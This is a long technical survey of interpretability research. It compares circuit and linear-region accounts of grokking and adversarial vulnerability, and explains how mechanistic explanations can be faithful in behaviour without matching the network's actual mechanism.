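Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still reduce the prediction loss by increasing its scores, which makes its answers more confident. Larger scores normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening a less efficient one.

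A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answers to new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of squared weight per example and generalising needs 2,000 units in total. Memorising then needs less squared weight than generalising with 1,000 examples, but more with 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover, here 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Above it, a network that learns the generalising circuit more slowly will memorise first and generalise later.

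They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that generalised and one that memorised, where training adjusted only the strength of each. The delay appeared when the generalising table was more efficient but was learned more slowly. If both were learned equally fast, test performance improved at once. If the generalising table was less efficient, test performance never improved.

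The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked should stop generalising if it goes on training with fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising then takes smaller weights than generalising. Nobody had reported this effect. Varma and colleagues tested it by training networks on all the addition problems and then on a subset. With a small enough subset, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the subset size at which this happened. The theory predicted this too, because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit needs smaller weights.

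Close to the critical size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six settled at partial generalisation long after fitting the training data, including one at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, because it allowed such mixtures but did not require them.

The theory relies on weight decay, but other researchers have observed grokking without it, though grokking is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits. They also assume that the generalising circuit grows slowly, and don't explain why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) looks for the cause of the circuit's slow growth in the architecture. A standard network has to align its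 waves and suppress unwanted differences in size while it moves information between tokens. The paper predicts that an architecture with no room for other ways of memorising would skip the long memorisation phase.

### Clock, Pizza and multiplication

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues named the multiplying algorithm the Clock and showed that networks can also learn another algorithm, the Pizza. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), they found that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel. A theory of grokking would then also have to explain which circuit grows in which network.

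The difference between the Clock and Pizza algorithms now looks smaller. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) describes a 2026 result by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who compared the two designs associated with these algorithms. One design has uniform attention and the other has trainable attention, but both learned geometrically and topologically equivalent representations and implemented the same algorithm. The second frequency that Yip and colleagues found in their pizza network fits this result, because with that frequency included, the network's scores follow the Clock's formula more closely than the Pizza's.

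Multiplication modulo 113 also seemed to need a different method, because researchers found many frequencies in networks trained on it instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to how they analysed the networks. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the frequencies are computed over the exponents instead of the numbers, the embedding again uses only a few, and the neurons group cleanly by frequency. Anyone tracking training with the ordinary frequencies would have missed the circuit as it formed.

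### Regions that move away from the data

Humayun and colleagues tracked the network's function during training rather than its parts. They measured local complexity, an estimate of how many region boundaries pass near an input. In most of their experiments, local complexity fell soon after training began. It then rose as boundaries gathered around the training and test points, generally until the network had fitted its training data. Later it fell again, in a phase they call region migration, which always began before the delayed improvement in performance.

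The region boundaries had collected along the decision boundary and left large regions around the training images. They had not only spread into empty space, because local complexity fell at random points too.

Much of this evidence concerns robustness rather than ordinary generalisation. An image classifier with standard settings usually improves on test images while it is still fitting the training images, so there is no delay to explain. Humayun and colleagues therefore tested their networks throughout training on images altered by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the loss while keeping every pixel close to its original value. Accuracy on the altered images began to rise long after accuracy on the originals had levelled off, a pattern they named delayed robustness.

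| Network | Data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four layers | 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST | Robustness rose after about 10,000 steps, around the start of the last fall in local complexity |
| The same, with starting weights multiplied by eight | MNIST | Test accuracy and robustness both rose late |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | Robustness began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched test accuracy by 200,000 |
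| Transformer | Modular addition | Region migration occurred during grokking |
| Transformer, 12 layers | Shakespeare, one character at a time | Accuracy on altered token embeddings rose as local complexity fell |

In a large region, the network applies the same affine map to an image and its close neighbours. That makes robustness more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A linear classifier has only one region, yet if its slope is steep enough, a tiny change to an image can change the predicted class.

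Region migration is not sufficient for generalisation either. Humayun and colleagues also observed it in networks trained on digits with random labels, where there is no pattern to find. Migration came later when these networks had more labels to memorise, whereas with correct labels, more data brought it forward. Circuit efficiency could explain the difference, since more correctly labelled data make memorising less efficient without affecting the efficiency of a general solution.

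### Where region migration fails

Batch normalisation removed delayed robustness in a convolutional network on CIFAR10, or at least postponed it beyond the end of training. Local complexity stayed higher around the data, the early fall disappeared, and the later migration was weaker. Humayun and colleagues explain this geometrically. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of a neuron's totals over a group of training examples, which tends to place the neuron's boundary in the middle of the data and so counteracts the movement of boundaries away from the data.

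In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising, with no sign of migration. That network also used batch normalisation, so the result doesn't count as a separate failure, but there is still no evidence of migration at that scale. Classifiers with batch normalisation generalise well, so region migration isn't necessary for generalisation, and the title *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* claims too much.

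Weight decay had an irregular effect on region migration, with some amounts making it happen earlier and others delaying it. Most of the experiments used no weight decay, so delayed robustness doesn't depend on weight decay, which is central to Varma and colleagues' theory.

Humayun and colleagues can explain why boundaries should end up near the decision boundary, where the function has to change quickly, but they say they don't know why the boundaries gather around the data first or why they move away so late.

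### Bounds on local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supply part of the missing theory. They add a little random noise to each neuron's bias and define local complexity as the average density of boundaries over the data. Take one neuron whose total is x, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Its boundary is most likely to lie at x = 0, where the density is 3.99. At x = 0.2 the density is only 0.54. For a whole network,

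local complexity ≈ Σ over neurons of the average of ‖∇z‖·ρ(z)

Here z is the neuron's total before its bias is added, ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the network's input, and ρ(z) is the density of the noisy threshold at z. The sum omits any neuron that cannot affect the output at the given input.

Patel and Montúfar prove that low local complexity limits how steeply the output changes on average near the data, which connects it to robustness. The limit also depends on how much the later layers can magnify a change, and that can itself vary during training. They then prove a limit on local complexity:

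local complexity ≤ C·R^L

R is the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) with which the network could compute the same function. L is the number of layers, and C depends on the architecture and the noise. In a four-layer network, halving R divides the limit by 16.

This bound connects the two explanations of grokking. If training moves a network from a memorising circuit to one that needs smaller weights, the bound on its local complexity also falls. But the local complexity itself need not fall, and the bound doesn't show where the remaining boundaries go.

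Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late drop in local complexity, along with smaller gradients and greater robustness, in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. More weight decay typically led to lower local complexity. This is compatible with the results of Humayun and colleagues, who saw weight decay irregularly affect the timing of migration, not the level of local complexity reached.

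Patel and Montúfar use a result by Lyu and colleagues to explain the delay. The weights stay near their starting values at first, and only later does weight decay move them towards a solution with a small norm. Patel and Montúfar call the connection heuristic because the result applies to smooth networks, and a ReLU network is not smooth at its boundaries. The result also doesn't account for the ascent phase. For shallow networks, their analysis implies that local complexity hardly changes while the weights remain near their starting values.

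### Speeding up grokking through the Jacobian

Observing that boundaries move does not show that the movement causes anything. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) instead intervened on the Jacobian, the matrix of a region's affine map. Their method, also called GrokAlign, adds to the loss a penalty for large Jacobian entries at the training points.

The simplest example of this is a network with no offsets, where f(x) = J·x. If x is (1, 0) and one row of J is (2, 3), the output for that row is 2. The 3 doesn't affect the output at x, but it makes the output sensitive to the second input. The nearest point where the output reaches zero is 0.55 away, compared with 1 if the row were (2, 0). A penalty on the size of J removes the 3, but ordinary training need not, because the output at x is the same with or without it.

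Walker and colleagues prove that, with no offsets and a limit on the size of the Jacobian J, the training loss is lowest when each row of J at a training point is a multiple of that point. The centroid is then also a multiple of the point. They therefore track training with centroid alignment, the cosine similarity between an input and its centroid.

On MNIST with enlarged starting weights, the penalty on the Jacobian cut the number of steps to 85% test accuracy by a factor of about 7.6. When Walker and colleagues instead kept the Jacobian fairly large, the network did not generalise. This is the best causal evidence for the geometric account, because opposite interventions on the same quantity had opposite effects on grokking.

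In 2026, Walker and colleagues compared training with and without GrokAlign on five tasks, using ten random starts for each. One task was exclusive-or with thousands of irrelevant inputs. Another was deciding whether the first three digits of a 40-digit binary string add up to an even or odd number.

| Task | Average epochs without GrokAlign | Average epochs with it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
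| Exclusive-or with noise | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
| Parity of three digits | 2,000 | 101 | 20 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

The addition network had a quadratic activation function, so its Jacobian changed continuously and it had no linear regions. Its speed-up is evidence that the Jacobian matters, but not that boundaries have to move.

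GrokAlign did not speed up grokking in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' experiment. It also left the embedding less concentrated on a few frequencies, which suggests that it was working against the Fourier circuit. When Walker and colleagues froze the embedding and output matrices, so that training could not shape them into circles, GrokAlign helped again. They conclude that it favours a "classification style" solution, but they did not work out how that solution computes its answers.

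Alignment can also rise for reasons unrelated to the right features. In the exclusive-or task, each input has two informative values of ±1 and 39,998 noise values of ±0.05. The informative part has length 1.4 and the noise has length 10. If a network used only the informative values, the cosine similarity between its centroid and the input could be at most 0.14, so perfect alignment requires giving weight to the noise. Walker and colleagues saw alignment rise as their network generalised, and again as it became robust. But their theorem describes the lowest loss on the training points, and by itself implies nothing about unseen points.

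### Geometry and circuit in the same training run

Fuentes and colleagues measured the local geometry of the Fourier circuit at 500 checkpoints from a run of the modulo-113 transformer. An ideal version of the circuit would multiply two complex numbers, which adds their angles. If one number stays fixed, this multiplication only rotates and rescales the plane, so small circles remain circles. In the trained network, small circles generally become ellipses. The Beltrami coefficient measures this distortion. Its magnitude is (r − 1)/(r + 1) for an ellipse r times as long as it is wide, provided the map doesn't also flip the plane, so a circle gives 0 and an ellipse twice as long as it is wide gives 1/3.

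The finished network solves all 12,769 problems, even though its median distortion at the five key frequencies is between 0.30 and 0.45 and it flips parts of the plane. This is possible because the task uses only 113 points on each circle and does not directly constrain the function between them. Maps of the distortion have sharp edges where ReLU neurons switch on or off, so the network's partition is visible in its Fourier circuit.

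Most of the geometric change had occurred by the end of the memorisation phase, long before most of the circuit had formed. The median distortion fell from 0.94 at the start to 0.49 at epoch 200 and 0.39 at epoch 1,400. It was still 0.39 at epoch 40,000, although it fluctuated in between. The key frequencies accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the output scores at epoch 2,400, and their share rose from 10% to 90% between epochs 5,400 and 11,400.

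Fuentes and colleagues also looked at individual problems at epoch 9,400, when the network solved about half of the unseen ones. If distortion caused the errors, it should have been greater where the right answer had a smaller lead over the wrong ones. The rank correlations between distortion and this lead were between −0.026 and −0.006, far weaker than the threshold of 0.2 they had set in advance.

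The timing comes from one run, and the paper makes no causal claim. The Beltrami coefficient describes the shape of a local map, not the density of region boundaries or the alignment of centroids, so the study does not directly test region migration. It does make it harder to treat "the geometry" as a single thing that changes when a network groks.

### Whether the explanations compete

Ungrokking is the most impressive prediction in this debate, because Varma and colleagues derived it from a theory of how efficient the two circuits are. They also derived the surprising prediction that the strength of weight decay would not affect the outcome. The closest equivalent in the geometric account is the prediction that a large Jacobian would block generalisation. Region migration began as an observation, and its link to generalisation does not hold with random labels or with batch normalisation.

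The circuit evidence, however, is much narrower. Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures because they had already reverse-engineered a small network. Nobody has isolated a comparable generalising circuit in the image classifiers that showed delayed robustness, so its existence there remains a hypothesis. Researchers can track local complexity in any of these classifiers, because measuring it does not require knowing how the network solves its task.

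For modular addition, the two descriptions fit together well. A network that memorises individual answers probably needs boundaries around individual examples, and would lose many of those boundaries as it discards the answers. Humayun and colleagues similarly compare the simpler partition late in training with the cleanup phase. The accounts differ only on whether boundary movement helps to produce generalisation or is a by-product of the change of circuit. GrokAlign, a geometric intervention that worked elsewhere, did not help the original transformer to build its Fourier circuit, which favours the circuit account here.

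Ungrokking offers a sharper test of whether region migration causes generalisation. Researchers could take a transformer that has learned modular addition, reduce its training set below the critical size, and measure local complexity as it returns to memorising. Region migration would look more like a cause if boundaries became dense again around the training examples before test accuracy fell. If test accuracy collapsed while local complexity stayed low, large regions around the data could not have kept the network generalising.

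## Two explanations of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gives a different answer, although the right answer is still the same. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, define it for a classifier f and an input x as a changed input x + δ for which

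‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The change δ is no larger than a chosen limit ε, and a person would still put the changed input in its original class. For images, ε is often so small that nobody can see the change.

Any account of what a network has learned should explain adversarial examples. If we explain a classifier's "cat" answers by its detection of ears and whiskers, but a change that leaves both plainly visible turns the answer into "truck", the decision must depend on something our account left out. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists several regularities that also need explaining. The changes look like noise, not like parts of the other class, and they often fool separately trained networks too. Adversarial training, which includes changed inputs in the training data, makes a network more robust and its neurons easier to interpret,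 but lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Two older explanations are still influential. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to thousands of input values can add up to a large change in the output. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small change to the input can erase.

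### Boundaries and slopes

In the region account, robustness depends on how close the nearest boundaries are and how steep the affine maps are on either side of them. Let m be the winning class's score minus a rival's. Inside a region, m is affine with a fixed gradient g, so changing the input by a distance ε can reduce m by at most ε‖g‖. No change of that size can therefore alter the answer if the whole neighbourhood of radius ε around the input lies in one region and m is greater than ε‖g‖ for every rival.

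The gradient g changes when the input crosses a boundary into another region, so the nearest misclassified input can be closer than the original region's formula implies. In the exclusive-or network, the input (0.7, 0.7) has s = 1.4 and an output of 1.8. If its region's formula, 2s − 1, applied everywhere, the nearest point with an output of 0.5 would be at s = 0.75, a distance of 0.46. But the slope changes from 2 to −4 at s = 1.5, so the output also falls to 0.5 at s = 1.875, which is only 0.34 away.

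Patel and Montúfar cite a 2019 study by Croce and colleagues that had already related region size to robustness. Their own bound on steepness holds only on average over the data, but an attacker needs just one vulnerable input.

### Massive activations

In some networks, a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than all the others. Sun and colleagues described these massive activations in language models in 2024 and found that they act as fixed biases. Setting them to zero badly damaged the models, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that massive activations also cause region migration, the movement of region boundaries away from the data late in training, which accompanies delayed robustness.

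During region migration, the activation vector that an input produces moves away from the next layer's boundaries, while the input itself stays fixed. The distance from an activation vector x to the boundary of a neuron with weights w and bias b is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the vector (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary, and (100, 1) is 59.8 from it.

Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the three largest activations, local complexity and robustness while training a fully connected network on MNIST digits, ResNet18 and two vision transformers on photographs, and a small GPT on Shakespeare. They also examined saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models. Massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness rose. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, so it is less likely that the networks had become resistant to only one method.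 For language models, the attacks altered the token embeddings rather than the text.

They then set the largest activations to zero in three trained models. Because this also lowered accuracy, they measured how many answers stayed the same under attack, whether or not those answers were right.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Answers unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
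| Small vision transformer | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

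The intervention raised local complexity, so massive activations help keep boundaries away. Their effect on robustness is harder to isolate. Removing a fixed bias that the model depends on may make its answers unstable for many reasons, and the random activations used as a control were far smaller. A fairer control would disturb the model by the same amount in another direction. Fahradyan and colleagues claim only that massive activations cause region migration and occur together with robustness.

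They also prove a guarantee. Suppose that activation x_k is massive and the other activations in the layer together have a length below η|x_k|, where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every neuron's weight on it, w_k, is larger in size than η times the length of the neuron's other weights. Then the activation vector is more than δ from every boundary in the layer if, for every neuron,

|x_k| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w_rest‖)

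For the neuron above, with η = 0.5 and δ = 1, x_k must exceed 2/0.2 = 10. At exactly 10, the massive activation contributes 6, the other activation subtracts at most 4 and the bias subtracts 1, which leaves the required distance of 1.

For a whole network, δ must grow by a factor of 1 + α at each layer, where α is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. With α = 1, the tenth layer needs 512 times the margin of the first. The condition on the weights is also strict. If a neuron has 200 weights of equal size, the 199 weights other than w_k have a combined length 14 times that of w_k, so the massive activation must be 14 times as large as all the others combined. Activations of about 2,000 in a vision transformer and 15,000 in ResNet18 may be large enough, but a single neuron with no weight on x_k would break the guarantee.

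The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry the massive activation forward. It does not cover attention or normalisation, and normalisation would rescale the activation before it reaches the next layer. The proof also does not guarantee that the answer is correct or even stable, since a steep map can change the answer within a region. When Black and colleagues scaled up activations, the predicted class kept changing even where boundaries were sparse.

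### Interference between features

The circuit account traces adversarial examples to superposition. In the pentagon example, where five features share two dimensions, the reading for feature A is

r_A = a + 0.31(b + e) − 0.81(c + d)

where a to e are the strengths of the five features. Raising b and e by 0.1 and lowering c and d by 0.1 increases the reading by 0.22, although a has not changed. The most harmful change of length ε moves the reading by 1.58ε, compared with ε if A had a dimension to itself. Ordinary inputs rarely contain such combinations, but an attacker can search for them. The changes would look like noise because the features involved have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

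*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first tested the idea in a network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it with a ReLU layer. The researchers controlled superposition by making the features rarer, which lets more of them share the same dimensions. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to apply this to real networks because good explanations that did not involve superposition already existed.

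Gorton and Lewis extended the test to 30 such networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so they tried the reverse, training networks to resist attacks and measuring the effect on features per dimension. Adversarial training lowered this number when feature rarity was held fixed, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. With their stronger attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. In that arrangement, an active feature gives its partner a negative reading, which the ReLU removes.

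*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of network to connect interference with non-robust features. Of the 100 features, 30 had values up to 6 and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This result was close to inevitable, because an attack of a tenth of the average input's length has a length of roughly 1 here, several times the largest value of a weak feature. The attack could therefore always mask a weak feature.

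Researchers cannot measure superposition directly in a real network because they don't know its true features, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 adversarially trained at different strengths. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had fewer overlapping features. This evidence is indirect, since activations could become simpler without the features overlapping less. In an ordinary ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128.

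Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with another measure. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i·log p_i

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is only 1.18. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In image classifiers, adversarial training raised this ratio when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network small. Robustness sometimes improved even as the ratio rose, so more superposition doesn't always mean more vulnerability. But F doesn't measure the angles between features, and the dip for opposite pairs suggests that their arrangement matters as well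 as their number.

### Adversarial examples without region boundaries

Stevinson and colleagues studied the arrangement directly. Their simplest network receives several pieces of evidence for each class and has to name the class with the largest total. Because the researchers could recompute the true class after any change, they could be sure that a successful attack had really caused a mistake. The network compresses its input into m dimensions with one matrix and calculates k class scores with another. For a change that favours class t over class s, they derived the best direction as

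δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e is the first matrix and w_t and w_s are the rows of the second for the two classes. The attacks that an optimiser found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is simply the gradient of a linear function and would hold with or without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause.

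Their controls are more persuasive. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With a fixed number of dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes rose. When the researchers kept one class's direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

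This network has no ReLU, so its whole input space is a single region. Its local complexity is zero with or without superposition, but only the version with superposition has adversarial examples. A network can therefore be vulnerable without nearby region boundaries. The region account can still describe the failure through the slopes of the network's single affine map, but those slopes come from the overlapping class directions.

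Shared interference may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the training inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how each attack would affect classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without the narrow layer, because it confined the activations to fewer dimensions. These correlations concern the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds,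 and the network with the two-dimensional layer was only 59% accurate on ordinary images. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Circuits on unusual inputs

If attacks work through many weak interactions, a circuit that researchers pruned using ordinary inputs may omit the connections those attacks use. The best-studied test of this is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which is usually described as finding the repeated name, suppressing it and outputting the other one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that repeat both names, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". These prompts are not strictly adversarial examples, since the change is obvious and the model usually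 still answers correctly, but the method described should fail on them.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model's score for "Mary" minus "John" | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", because the researchers who found the circuit had removed the other paths as unimportant. The circuit therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too. Restoring paths from the extra mentions of "Mary" brought the circuit closer to the model. The new circuits kept all 26 heads and added only 10 and 20 connections to the original 110, so the original circuit had the right heads but was missing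 some connections.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits on the model's own mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 ordinary prompts. The original circuit and three found by automated search agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Mistakes tend to be close calls, which any approximation might reverse, but a gap remained when they compared mistakes with equally close correct answers. On another task, predicting the next argument in a Python docstring, one circuit reproduced mistakes slightly better than correct answers.

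They then looked for the influences missing from the compact circuit. Adding the outputs of selected heads at 63 positions raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% in new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on mistakes to at most 41.3%. One missing influence was the weak effect of the object being given, which produced most of the newly reproduced mistakes. In 107 of these 137 mistakes, replacing the information about that object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name. Whether John gives a bone or a snack should be irrelevant to who receives it, so these mistakes resemble adversarial examples, though nobody designed them.

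Even harmless rewording can change the signals that a circuit carries. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 fall into two families, one for each order of the names. One name-moving head works in both families but receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, a cue that is unavailable in the other order. In Pythia-160M, the families depend on the sentence's wording instead. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) recommends that researchers not assume a circuit will either be reused or fail in a new setting.

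### Comparing the explanations on one network

The two explanations use different terms, but they overlap. In the pentagon, when A is active, its neighbour B is only 0.09 below the threshold of 0.4. B would be 0.4 below the threshold if the two directions were perpendicular, and 1.4 below if they were opposite. Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable by leaving activations close to boundaries.

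A region account that includes slopes can describe any adversarial example in a ReLU network, so no experiment could count against it. The claim worth testing is that the density of boundaries near an input determines robustness. It differs from the interference explanation in at least three cases:

| Comparison | If boundary density decides robustness | If interference decides it |
|---|---|---|
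| Boundaries move away but features overlap as before | Robustness improves | Robustness hardly changes |
| Features overlap less but boundaries are equally dense | Robustness hardly changes | Robustness improves |
| Two networks have similar feature directions but different partitions | Few attacks transfer | Many attacks transfer |

Nobody appears to have compared these predictions on one network. Fahradyan and colleagues measured local complexity but not superposition. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition or interference, as did Stevinson and colleagues, but neither group measured region boundaries. Observation alone may not distinguish the two explanations, because Bereska and colleagues found that superposition drops sharply during grokking, when local complexity also falls.

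Researchers could start with the network that Elhage and colleagues used. Its output is relu(WᵀWx + b), so the matrix W determines how much the features overlap, while changing b moves the boundaries without affecting the overlap. Researchers could vary b alone, then vary W and readjust b to keep the boundaries equally far from the data. They would have to compare versions with similar errors on ordinary inputs, because a bad enough b would spoil the reconstruction.

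A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 would be a more realistic test, because both sides have already used one. Its narrow layer would control the overlap between classes, and researchers could record local complexity, overlap and robustness throughout a long training run. If robustness improved late while overlap stayed constant, interference between classes could not explain the improvement. If wider layers made the network more robust at the same local complexity, boundary density could not be the whole explanation.

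## How each account can mislead

Comparing the two accounts assumes that each describes the network correctly, but an explanation can match everything a researcher has measured and still be wrong about how the network produces its answers. The exclusive-or network is small enough to show this exactly.

### One function, two mechanisms

For any number z, relu(z) = z + relu(−z). Applying this to both neurons turns the network's formula, 2·relu(s − 0.5) − 6·relu(s − 1.5), into

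y = 8 − 4s + 2·relu(0.5 − s) − 6·relu(1.5 − s)

The output is the same for every input. The linear regions are also the same, with the same three rules, and so are the Jacobian, the whole-network centroids and the decision boundary. The mechanism is different. A direct path from input to output now supplies 8 − 4s, and each neuron is on where the original one was off. On binary inputs, one neuron represents "neither" and the other "not both". The difference appears when someone ablates the neuron whose boundary is at s = 1.5:

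| Inputs | Output of both networks | Original after ablation | Rewritten after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The ablation changes only the output for (1,1) in the original network, and every output except that one in the rewritten network. Nobody could have predicted this from the function's regions. The activation patterns do differ, but they describe the neurons, which can't be determined from the function alone. The regions don't capture such differences, which is convenient for checking outputs but a serious gap for predicting what an edit to the weights would do.

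*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The original circuit is behaviourally faithful to the rewritten network on every input, but it is not explanatorily faithful.

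### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits can distinguish these two networks, but a single network can have many circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on exclusive-or, enumerated its possible circuits, and found 85 that solved the task perfectly when run alone. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, accepting any label that fitted the neuron's activations and the labels in the previous layer. The circuits had an average of 536 valid labellings each, and 45,543 in total.

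In the original two-neuron network, the first neuron, h1, takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.5. A cut between 0 and 0.5 makes it mean "at least one", and a cut between 0.5 and 1.5 makes it mean "both". The second label fails in this network because both neurons would then mean "both", and nothing would separate (0,0) from (1,0). But if h1 has a duplicate, h1 can keep the first label while the duplicate takes either one, which is where the extra labels come from.

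Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. They tested two of the 56 logical formulas that could compute exclusive-or at this depth. For both formulas, they found perfect matches between the formula's variables and groups of neurons, 159 in total. In a perfect match, swapping values between inputs always has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

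The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when a network learned several logic gates at once, but levelled off after four gates. Large models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests. The same algorithm in different neurons also counts as two incompatible explanations, so duplicated neurons alone can inflate the totals.

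Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A match is therefore informative only if the researcher has restricted the map, usually by requiring it to be linear, and that restriction is an assumption about how the network stores information.

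*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect several circuits for the same behavior in large models. A circuit's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its connections. With enough connections, some very different subsets have nearly the same sum, just as 5 + 1 and 4 + 2 both make 6. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, these subsets also give the same answer. This proves that such circuits exist, but not that they are common among the ones researchers find.

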